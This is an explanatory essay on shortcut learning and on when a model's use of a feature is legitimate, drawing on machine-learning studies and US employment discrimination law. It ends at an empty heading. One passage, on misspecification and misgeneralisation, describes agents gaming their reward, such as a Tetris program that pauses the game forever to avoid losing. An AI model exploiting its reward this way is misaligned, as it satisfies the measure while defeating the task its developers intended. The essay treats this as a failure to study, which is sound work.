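# When a Model's Reliance on a Feature Is a Legitimate Part of Its Task

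## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a job application, into an output, such as a label or a score. It learns the rule linking the two from examples supplied by its developers, as a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs closely match those examples. The resulting rule can use any property of the input that improves the match, including some that have little to do with the task the developers intended. Machine-learning researchers and employment lawyers have each developed ways to decide when using a property is a legitimate part of a task. Two cases from image recognition show why such tests are needed.

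### Cows, camels and chest X-rays

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial image tagger that labelled cows on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal, and it labelled another seaside picture "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are weak evidence, but the paper also reports error rates for a classifier trained on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten locations and tested on the same kinds of animal at nine others. The classifier mislabelled 19 percent of the animals at familiar locations and 41 percent at new ones, although the mix of species was similar.

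*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents an explicit thought experiment in which a network trains on images of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, then labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Later accounts can read as if someone had run this experiment. The weakness it illustrates is real, however, and has persisted in models built since 2018. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested 18 variants of CLIP, a widely used type of model that matches images with text, for reliance on backgrounds. In one of its examples, a model identifies a water ouzel, a bird that lives around fast streams, by the surrounding water.

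The medical case comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested it on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals but 0.815 on those from Indiana. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2 percent at the NIH, so ranking the training hospitals' patients by hospital alone would score 0.861.

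The study gives only indirect evidence for the popular claim that the network read a small metal token, which technicians place on the patient and which looked different from one hospital to the next. The heat maps that highlight the token come from a separate network, which the team trained to identify the hospital. That network was right for more than 99.9 percent of images from the two training hospitals, and it did not need the token. In a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

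The evidence about the pneumonia model itself comes from a different experiment. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When the pneumonia rate was 5 percent at both, the AUC was nearly the same on new images from the training hospitals (0.739) and on images from Indiana (0.732). When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and dropped to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used signs of the hospital, but it doesn't show whether the token was one of them.

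### Terms

A *feature* is a property of the input, either given (a column in a table) or learned (a texture in an image). A model *relies* on a feature when changing that feature alone can change the model's output. In symbols, a model f relies on feature A if f(x) ≠ f(x′) for some pair of inputs x and x′ that differ only in A.

The definition does not determine whether a model's reliance on a feature is legitimate. A good pneumonia detector relies on cloudy patches in the lungs, and nobody objects to that. The definition is also harder to apply than it looks, because features are often correlated. It is hard to change an X-ray's hospital of origin without changing anything else in the image. Zech and colleagues varied the training data instead.

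The *intended task* is what the people responsible for a model want it to do, including in cases absent from the training data. The *target* is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, and the *construct* is the quality that those people want the target to measure. The target can differ from the construct without anyone noticing. In the X-ray study, the construct was pneumonia, but the target at Mount Sinai was a label that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The software counted a report as positive even if it mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

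Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training data and on ordinary tests but fails where the intended rule would succeed. They note that the phenomenon is much older than the name, and retell a story about laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, despite having poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint.

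A model that relies on a shortcut can still perform well at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. Zech and colleagues warned that a network might learn to detect the tube, and that models of this sort could generalise well from one hospital to another and still be of little clinical use. Such a network would miss a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department, who has no tube yet and still needs a diagnosis. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for this shortcut in a medical relative of CLIP and found patterns of confidence consistent with it. However, the difference in AUC was small (0.840 with tubes and 0.812 without), and the labels were unreliable. Of five images they inspected by eye, three were labelled "no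 drain" but contained one.

A *proxy* is a measured variable that stands in for an unmeasured one. Geirhos and colleagues recount the case of a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from proxies such as the name of a women's college. In statistics, a *spurious correlation* is one that is not causal, but machine-learning researchers often use the phrase for any correlation that the developer does not want the model to use.

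### Encoding a feature without relying on it

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a *representation*, that the next layer takes as input. Researchers often study a representation by training a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some feature from it. If the probe succeeds, the network *encodes* the feature, but this does not show that the network relies on it.

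A model's representation can contain information that the model doesn't use. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) makes this point after an earlier study had predicted patients' race from the representations of a disease-detection model. It gives the example of coloured shapes scattered on a plane. Suppose an item's colour depends on the sum of its two coordinates and its shape on their difference. A network that sorts items by colour needs both coordinates, so anyone with access to its representation can also work out the shape, even though the network doesn't use shape to sort. Similarly, a disease detector could encode race with or without using it, and a successful probe doesn't show which is the case.

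Researchers intervene on a model to separate the information it uses from the information it merely contains. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erased one property at a time from the representations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 percent of the time (always giving the more common answer would score 59 percent). Erasing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at word prediction, which was 94.0 percent before and 94.2 percent after. Erasing detailed parts of speech, which a probe could detect about as well, cut accuracy from 94 percent to 12. Erasing the same number of random directions cut it to 56 percent, so some of the damage came from removing that many directions, but much of it did not. Across the six properties tested, a probe's success had no significant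 correlation with the property's importance to the model. Elazar and colleagues caution that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer needed them.

A model can also rely on information that a probe reads poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) took a vision model that counts objects and transplanted parts of its internal state from one image to another. In the middle layers, a probe read the count poorly, but a transplant could change the answer from one to two. In the final layers, a probe could read the count correctly more than 90 percent of the time from the state at image patches containing objects, but transplanting that state did not change the answer. The study used one small model and artificial images, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

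*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often models use the features they encode. It examined 945 combinations of feature, task and model for networks that process recordings of brain activity. The network both encoded and used the feature in 69 percent of them, and only encoded it in 21 percent. Networks in that setting therefore used roughly three in four of the features they encoded, so finding that a feature is encoded is a reason to look for reliance but not enough to establish it.

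### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

Even if a developer knows exactly which features a model relies on, the training data cannot show which of them belong to the task. Geirhos and colleagues showed why with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The pictures could therefore be sorted perfectly in at least three ways: by shape, by number of white pixels, or by location. The network learned to use location, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance.

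Nothing in the training pictures shows that location is the wrong rule, because all three rules give the same outputs on them. The rules also give the same outputs on any test set with the same arrangement, so scores on such data can't distinguish between them. The labels don't help either, because the label "moon" gives the answer without showing how to reach it. Other cases have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Bell and Wang (2026) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one training finds.

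The training process largely determines which of these rules a network learns. Networks tend to learn rules that are easy for them, whether or not the developer wanted those rules, and a network's design affects which rules are easy. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have learned the location rule at all.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) extends this point with a set of bird photographs that researchers often use to study backgrounds. The usual task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance, so a model that relies on the water or trees behind the bird has taken a shortcut. But if a developer wanted to classify the birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the distraction, even though the photographs and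 labels would be the same.

New data can rule out particular rules. With a few thousand images of cows on beaches, the rule "green means cow" would often fail. But someone has to decide to collect those images and label them "cow", and that decision already draws on an idea of the intended task. More data of the same kind as before would not rule out the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues observed in 2020 that even very large datasets usually allow many shortcuts, and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in recent models that answer questions about images. These models may report an object that is missing from the picture because it usually appears with that background.

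### A wrong target and a wrong rule

A model may learn an unintended rule because of misspecification or misgeneralisation. *Misspecification* means that the target, or the reward for an agent that learns by trial and error, differs from what the developers intended. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program meant to learn Tetris that instead learned to pause the game forever to avoid losing. *Misgeneralisation* means that the target was right on the training data, but the model learned a different rule that also fits that data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the standard example, an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end of the level.

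In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues stressed that the second kind of failure can occur even when the specification is correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the specification incorrect in cases like Tetris and underspecified in cases like the coin. The remedy depends on which fault is present. Moving the coin around during training would have separated the two rules, because only one of them would have kept earning the reward. More games of Tetris would have changed nothing, because in every game pausing satisfies a reward for not losing. A system can have both faults at once.

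### A screener for repair technicians

Suppose a company that repairs household appliances receives far more job applications than it can read, so it trains a model to score applicants using the records of technicians it has employed. The target is the rating each technician's supervisor gave after the first year, and the construct is how well the person does the job. The company finds that the model relies on three features: the applicant's score on a practical repair test, their home postcode, and a hobby named on the résumé, restoring old radios. Changing any one of these while keeping the rest of the application the same changes the score.

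The repair test looks like the work itself, but a timed bench exercise may reward speed that customers don't care about, or familiarity with the brand of washing machine used. The postcode looks unrelated to skill, but technicians who live close to their customers may reach urgent jobs sooner. It may also stand in for income or ethnicity, which may have influenced the supervisors' ratings too. The radio hobby could be a sign of long practice with circuits, but it could equally be a coincidence among a handful of well-rated technicians, or something more common among older men. These possibilities leave open whether each feature belongs to the task of choosing good technicians.

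There are at least four views, from different fields, of when a model's reliance on a feature is legitimate. On the first, a feature is legitimate if it improves predictions for the applicants the company will actually meet. Employment law requires more when a criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage, because the employer must then show that the criterion is connected to the work. The causal view is based on how the outcome comes about, and a feature is legitimate if its link with the outcome should hold when circumstances change. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it did in the past. On the fourth view, legitimacy depends on what the model is for and on the reasons the people responsible can give for using the feature. This is close to the position of Bell and Wang, who hold that the choice of correlations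 depends on the developer's intent.

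## The view that predictive power is enough

On the predictive view, a feature belongs to a model's task if using it improves the model's predictions of the target on the cases it will be used on, whether or not anyone can explain why. If the repair company finds that applicants who restore old radios later earn better ratings, and the pattern holds among new applicants, then the hobby is as legitimate a feature as the repair test. The view takes the target as given, so a feature can count as legitimate even if the target is badly chosen.

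The first argument for the view is that people are bad at judging what is relevant. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, a law review article critical of automated hiring, accepts that employers who rely on intuition and subjective assessment may bring considerable bias to their decisions. Kim also mentions a finding that employees who had installed a new web browser stayed in their jobs longer than those who used the one already on the computer. Few recruiters would have thought to ask applicants about their browser. The chief scientist of Gild, a company that sold hiring software, put the view this way: "Let's put everything in and let the data speak for itself."

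Banning odd features also leads to more mistakes when a banned feature carries information about the target that no other feature carries. A company then turns away good technicians, or a hospital misses cases of pneumonia. The predictive view even counts the signs of which hospital an X-ray came from, in the study by Zech and colleagues, as a legitimate feature for a model that would only ever serve the two training hospitals. Doctors likewise take into account how common a disease is where they work.

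### Features that people cannot see

An *adversarial example* is an input, usually a picture, that someone altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a network gets it wrong. Many researchers had treated such errors as aberrations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the alterations change real patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the label.

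"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" writes the label y as +1 or −1 and treats a feature f as a function that turns a picture x into a number. A feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it is positively correlated with the correct label. It is *robust* if it remains useful after an adversary makes the most damaging small change they can to the picture. Ordinary training rewards usefulness regardless of robustness.

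To test whether non-robust features predict anything, the researchers took a photograph of, for example, a dog, picked another class at random, such as cat, and altered the pixels slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat. They then labelled the altered picture "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled throughout. Yet a new network trained only on such pictures correctly labelled 63.3 percent of ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, where guessing would score about 10 percent. Training on the original photographs gave 95.3 percent. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one (every dog might become a cat), so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class. The network still scored 43.7 percent, which it could not have done by relying on visible features such as tails and ears.

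Later work has narrowed this result. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes invisible features that are entangled with meaningful ones from those that are artefacts of the dataset. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested non-robust features with training methods that use no labels. On one set of photographs, a network trained with labels on non-robust features alone kept 64.5 percent of the accuracy it had with full pictures. With a method that learns to match altered copies of the same picture, it kept 7.4 percent. Robust features kept 88.0 percent with labels and 77.5 percent with the matching method. They concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

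Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the relabelling result but found that some adversarial examples exploit a weakness in one particular network rather than any predictive feature. When they applied routine changes such as flips and crops to examples chosen because they did not fool other networks, about 86 percent went back to their original label. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label about 95 percent of the time.

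Some features that people can't see do predict the label, and people would have excluded them as irrelevant, which still gives the predictive view some support. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that removing such features made networks less accurate on natural images, and raises the question of whether people would use them too if they could recognise them. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so an artefact of the collection would have predicted the label well in both.

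### Which cases count

Suppose a model must classify images as cows or camels, with equal numbers of each, using two cues: the background and the animal's shape. The background indicates the correct label in 95 percent of training images but only 50 percent of images in deployment. The shape indicates the correct label in 90 percent of images in both settings, and the two cues' errors are independent. The table shows the number of correct answers per 1,000 images.

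| Images counted | Following the background | Following the shape |
|---|---|---|
| All like the training data | 950 | 900 |
| Nine tenths like the training data, one tenth like those in use | 905 | 900 |
| Half and half | 725 | 900 |
| All like those in use | 500 | 900 |

Combining the cues does not produce more correct answers than using the better cue alone. On images like the training data, the cues conflict in 140 cases out of 1,000. The background is right in 95 of those and the shape in 45, so the best policy is to follow the background every time, and the shape adds no correct answers. On images like those in use, the cues conflict in 500 cases out of 1,000 and the shape is right in 450 of them, so the background adds none. If a share q of the images resembles the training data, the background is right with probability 0.5 + 0.45q, which exceeds the shape's 0.9 only when q is greater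 than 8/9.

The verdict on the background therefore depends on which cases count and, to some extent, on how the developer scores the model. If the score uses the model's stated probabilities and not just its final answers, the background helps a little whenever q is above zero, because a cue that is right more than half the time carries some information.

The definition does refer to the cases the model will meet, as a defender can point out, but applying it requires a forecast of those cases, which the training data do not contain. Even a perfect forecast would not settle how much each case should matter, and someone has to decide that before applying the predictive test. If only one cow in ten thousand stands on a beach, a model that fails on every one of them loses almost no average accuracy. Such failures may be acceptable when tagging holiday photographs, but not when detecting a collapsed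 lung in patients who do not yet have a chest tube, however rare those patients are in the data.

### Features that are easy to use

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) found that models don't always use a feature as much as its predictive value warrants, so training does not enforce the predictive view by itself. The paper distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input.

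They generated artificial data in which each example had two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90 percent of the time, and the sign of the shortcut feature matched it at most that often. They spread each number across 100 input values and made the shortcut more available by amplifying its share of the signal. Because they had designed the data, they could calculate how far the statistically best classifier would rely on each feature. That classifier makes some use of the shortcut when the two features are correlated. They defined *shortcut bias* as the trained model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's.

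When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. In one set of experiments, where the shortcut was right 85 percent of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's, the bias toward the shortcut grew as the researchers added layers. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of such a network, that the more available of two equally predictive features has more influence.

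The effect also appeared in photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The researchers kept the bird's appearance 99 percent predictive and made the background increasingly predictive during training. Accuracy on birds shown against the "wrong" background fell much further than it would have for the best classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy again.

These results refute a claim about what networks do, but not the predictive view, which is about what they should do. On that view, a network that relies on the background more than the evidence warrants is making a mistake, because it would predict better if it relied on the background less. Defending the view this way means that legitimacy becomes a matter of degree, and that a developer can no longer argue that a feature must be predictive because the model uses it heavily. Outside artificial data, the developer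 also usually doesn't know what the best classifier would do.

### Whether the test is empty

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against discrimination at work, an employer whose hiring criterion disadvantages a protected group must show that the criterion is job related and consistent with business necessity. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) pointed out that a criterion can meet this requirement by predicting employment outcomes, and that data mining is designed to find such correlations. Kim calls the resulting test a tautology. The algorithm selects variables because they correlate with the target, so the model passes automatically if the employer only has to prove correlation in the same data.

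The objection succeeds against anyone who would accept a correlation in the training records as sufficient. The predictive view also requires the feature to work on new cases, and many features would fail that test. Suppose the repair company checks 1,000 irrelevant details of its technicians' résumés against their ratings, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. About 50 will seem to matter through luck alone, and only two or three of those would pass again in a new group of technicians. This check, a simple form of what employment lawyers call criterion-related validation, therefore screens out most chance correlations.

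A significance test can be a very weak requirement when the dataset is large. In records on a million people, a correlation of 0.002 is statistically significant, although it accounts for only about 0.0004 percent of the variation in the target. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes replacing significance tests with more flexible tests of reasonableness, and basing validity on the essential functions of the job. A defender of the predictive view could accept the first proposal and require a feature to improve predictions by a worthwhile amount, but the second proposal bases validity on something other than prediction.

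*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a reply to Barocas and Selbst, describes a fictional court case in a city of animals. The police department hires using a model that predicts officers' performance and favours carnivores, and nobody can explain why it does either. In the sample before the court, two carnivores have performance ratings of 100 and 200, and two herbivores have 50 and 150. The model gives both carnivores 150 and both herbivores 100. These scores match each group's average, so they predict performance, but they contain no information beyond the animal's diet. Fresh data cannot remove this problem, because the same pattern could hold among next year's applicants.

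The fictional court requires the department to show that the scores both correlate with performance and explain it. Kim similarly argues that an employer should have to show that a model with biased results is statistically valid and substantively meaningful. A defender of the predictive view can reply that a model that could tell the weaker carnivore from the stronger herbivore would predict better, so the view favours finding one. But if the department lacks the data to build such a model, group membership is the best predictor left, and the view counts relying on it as legitimate. The predictive test does have content, but it can't distinguish a measure of ability from a disguised measure of group membership.

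Defenders of this view also have a reason to want explanations, because an explanation is evidence about how well a model will predict in the future. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) reviewed 19 companies that sold automated assessments of job applicants. They warned that a correlation nobody can explain, such as one between the cadence of a candidate's voice and job performance, may not last or hold for other applicants.

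### A true generalisation that the law rejects

In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against using sex to set pension contributions, even though there was no doubt that sex helped predict lifespan. The city's Department of Water and Power had determined from mortality tables and its own experience that its female employees would live a few years longer than its male employees on average, which made their pensions more expensive. It therefore required all women, including those who would die early, to pay larger contributions. The Court held that this violated Title VII because the law protects individuals, even where a generalisation about their group is true.

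Defenders of the predictive view can point out that any prediction about a person generalises from other people. Some applicants who do badly on the repair test would have made good technicians, but nobody concludes that the company must stop testing. The objection in *Manhart* must therefore be to generalising by sex, which the statute names. On this account, sex is relevant to the cost of a pension, and the law forbids employers to use it for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

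That reply is coherent, but it gives up the claim that predictive power is enough. Predictive power would determine which features are relevant, and some other standard would determine which ones an employer may use. It is less clear how far *Manhart* extends, because the department in that case used sex openly, whereas the repair company's model uses a postcode that may only stand in for ethnicity. *Incomprehensible Discrimination* suggests how small that difference can be. A model that gave 150 points to applicants from the two carnivores' home districts and 100 to everyone else would reproduce the police department's scores exactly in the sample, without recording what anyone eats.

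## The view from employment law that a criterion must relate to the job

The employer in *Manhart* openly sorted people by sex, but most hiring criteria never mention a protected group. American law handles those criteria through the doctrine of *disparate impact*. A neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful, whatever the employer's purpose, unless the employer shows that the practice relates to the job. Courts and psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about what counts as proof, so the doctrine is the oldest worked-out test of whether a criterion belongs to a task.

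Employment law offers no general theory of relevance, because an employer must justify a criterion only when it disadvantages a protected group. If the repair company preferred applicants who restore old radios, and this disadvantaged no protected group, Title VII would not prohibit the preference even if the hobby had no bearing on repair work.

### The three steps of a case

Congress wrote disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Both sides of the present dispute accept the order of proof. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes three steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion in which it otherwise seeks to narrow the doctrine. The claimant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must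 then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proposing an alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

A common test for the disparity is the *four-fifths rule* from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted together in 1978. Suppose 80 people from one group apply to the repair company and it hires 48 of them, or 60 percent. From another group, 40 people apply and it hires 12, or 30 percent. The second rate divided by the first is 0.5, which is below 0.8, so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. The company would have had to hire at least 20 of the 40 to meet the threshold, since hiring 19 gives a ratio of 0.79.

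The ratio does not account for sample size. Hiring 6 of 10 people from one group and 3 of 10 from another also gives 0.5, but chance often produces a gap like that, whereas it would produce the gap in the larger example less than one time in a hundred. The four-fifths rule is therefore only a rule of thumb, and courts also look at statistical significance.

The requirement to name a particular practice is hard to meet when the employer uses a machine learning model, because the model may combine hundreds of features and an applicant rarely knows what they are. The 1991 Act lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. If a court did this with a model, the employer would have to justify the model as a whole, and a useless feature could escape scrutiny because the others are useful. An employer that can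 change one feature at a time and record the effect on the score would have trouble arguing that the features cannot be separated, but the applicant usually lacks the access needed to run this test.

### Diplomas at a power station

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). At a power station in North Carolina, Duke Power had employed Black workers only in the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. It required a high-school diploma for the better departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men.

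Duke Power had not studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to the work. A vice-president testified that the company expected them to improve the general quality of the workforce. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs satisfactorily without a diploma. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. The Court held that any test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

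*Griggs* rejects general merit as a justification for a job requirement. An employer that requires a diploma must connect it to the position being filled, even if diplomas go with diligence or a good memory and the employer sincerely prefers people who have those qualities. Duke Power lost because it had no evidence of a connection, so the Court did not have to decide whether a bare correlation between diplomas and job performance would have been enough.

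### Height in a prison

*Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) concerned an employer's use of height and weight as a proxy for strength. Alabama required its prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Dianne Rawlinson, a graduate in correctional psychology, fell short of the weight minimum. Together the two minimums excluded about 41 percent of American women and less than 1 percent of men. Alabama argued that guards need strength and that height and weight are related to strength, but it offered no evidence of how closely. The Court said that if strength was a genuine requirement, the state could adopt and validate a test that measured it directly.

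A direct test of strength can predict a guard's performance better than height does. Suppose height is related to performance only through strength, height and strength correlate at 0.5, and strength and performance correlate at 0.4. Height then correlates with performance at 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. A test that correlates with actual strength at 0.9 would correlate with performance at 0.36, so even an employer who cares only about prediction should prefer the test. It will also usually exclude fewer women, because it does not reject strong people for being short.

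The predictive view and *Dothard* can disagree when the direct test of strength is poor. If the test had a correlation of only 0.4 with actual strength, its correlation with performance would be 0.16, and height would be the better predictor. Combining the two might also give the best prediction. In either case, height would stay in the model under the predictive view. Under *Dothard*, the state would at least have to produce evidence for using height, and a claimant could still argue that a better strength test would serve the state just as well.

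The principle also depends on correctly stating the quality the job requires. Justice Rehnquist, who agreed with the result on height and weight, observed that Alabama had argued only for actual strength. It might have argued that guards need to *look* strong, so that prisoners are less inclined to misbehave. Height would then be part of the quality itself, and a test of lifting power would not measure it. The Court never ruled on such a claim, but the observation shows how much an employer can gain by redescribing what it wants.

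*Dothard* suggests that the repair company could replace two of its three features with more direct measures of what the job requires. If the postcode is useful because technicians who live nearby reach urgent jobs sooner, the company can ask about travel time. If the radio hobby is useful because it shows experience with circuits, the company can test knowledge of circuits, which would also identify applicants who learned about them in other ways. If the postcode still improves the predictions after travel time is in the model, it may be acting as a proxy for income or ethnicity, and the company no longer has a job-related reason for using it.

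### Three kinds of validation

*Validation* means gathering evidence that a selection procedure measures or predicts what the job requires. The Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds of validation. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes the Guidelines' definitions of these kinds but objects to the rules based on them.

*Criterion-related* validity rests on data showing that the procedure predicts, or correlates significantly with, important elements of work behaviour. The repair company could give its bench test to applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with the new hires' performance a year later. A quicker option is to test the technicians it already employs and compare their scores with their current ratings.

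*Content* validity requires data showing that the procedure is representative of important aspects of the job. For example, a bench test would qualify if applicants had to find and repair a fair sample of the faults that technicians see most often. Under the Guidelines, employers cannot use content validity to support tests of general traits such as intelligence or personality, because those tests do not reproduce any part of the work.

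*Construct* validity rests on data showing that the procedure measures a characteristic important for success in the job. The company might use a puzzle to measure how well candidates reason about hidden faults. It would have to show both that the puzzle measures this ability and that the ability matters for repair work.

All of these depend on *job analysis*, a systematic study of what people in the position do and which parts of it matter. Without one, nobody can say whether a bench test covers the important tasks or whether a supervisor's rating reflects them. The Guidelines make an exception for some criterion-related studies, in which an employer can use measures such as production rate, absence or length of service without a full job analysis if it can show that these measures matter to it. The exception matters a good deal for machine learning, because length of service is easy to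 record and therefore tempting to use as the target for a hiring model.

A small employer rarely has enough workers to validate by correlation. The repair company would need about 85 technicians with both test scores and ratings to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5 percent significance level. The Guidelines therefore let employers rely on studies done elsewhere if the jobs are similar enough. Content validation doesn't require a large sample, so a firm with ten technicians can justify a well-made bench test more easily than a trained model.

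Which of the three kinds of validation an employer uses determines how far the legal view departs from the predictive one. An employer that validates only by correlation is making a predictive argument, but the outcome must also be an important part of the work. Content validation examines what the test contains, and a postcode or a browser could never pass it. Construct validation requires an explanation of why the feature predicts the outcome. An employer needs only one of the three, which is why critics such as Barocas and Selbst could say that a data-mining model meets the legal standard almost by design.

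### What a correlation of 0.3 shows

Researchers usually summarize a criterion-related study with a *validity coefficient*, the correlation between scores on the procedure and a measure of performance. Personnel psychologists regard 0.3 as respectable. At that value, differences in test scores account for 9 percent of the variation in measured performance (0.3 squared).

Even a relationship that small would matter to an employer. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of people who score in the top half will also perform in the top half, compared with 40 percent of those who score in the bottom half. An employer that hires only from the top tenth of scorers will get people who perform, on average, about half a standard deviation better than applicants picked at random.

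A coefficient of 0.3 does not show why the procedure predicts. In the fictional police case from *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, the model's scores correlate with the officers' ratings at 0.45, even though the scores are based only on diet. The coefficient also does not show that supervisors' ratings measure good work, a problem the Supreme Court faced in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975).

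The Guidelines partly address the worry that any correlation will be significant in a large enough dataset. They require stronger evidence when a procedure does more harm to a group, so a procedure with a large adverse impact will face close review if its correlation is low and comes from a study of many people.

Estimates of how well common hiring procedures predict job performance have fallen recently because researchers have questioned a correction for *restriction of range*. Employers have performance records only for the people they hired. If they hired those with high scores, the scores vary little and the correlation with performance shrinks, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that earlier reviews had over-adjusted by applying large corrections even to studies of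 existing employees, where restriction is usually slight. The table compares some of the new estimates with those in an influential 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter.

| Procedure | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
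| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that studies of existing employees can also have serious range restriction, and that leaving out the correction therefore makes the procedures look worse than they are. Sackett's group answered that it opposed corrections only where there was no sound information to base them on. The two groups have not agreed on a figure. In 2024, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues published a further analysis, limited to studies from this century, with an even lower estimate for cognitive ability of 0.22.

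How selection procedures rank against each other matters to the legal test at least as much as how well each one predicts job performance. Cognitive tests used to rank among the best predictors, so an employer could defend their disparate impact on the ground that little else predicted as well, but on the new figures structured interviews predict better. According to Sackett and colleagues, the average gap between Black and white candidates is also much smaller on structured interviews (0.23 standard deviations) than on cognitive tests (0.79). If that holds for a particular job, the claimant has an obvious alternative to propose. Interviews cost more to run, however, which raises the disputed question of how much the employer has to show.

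### How strict the test is

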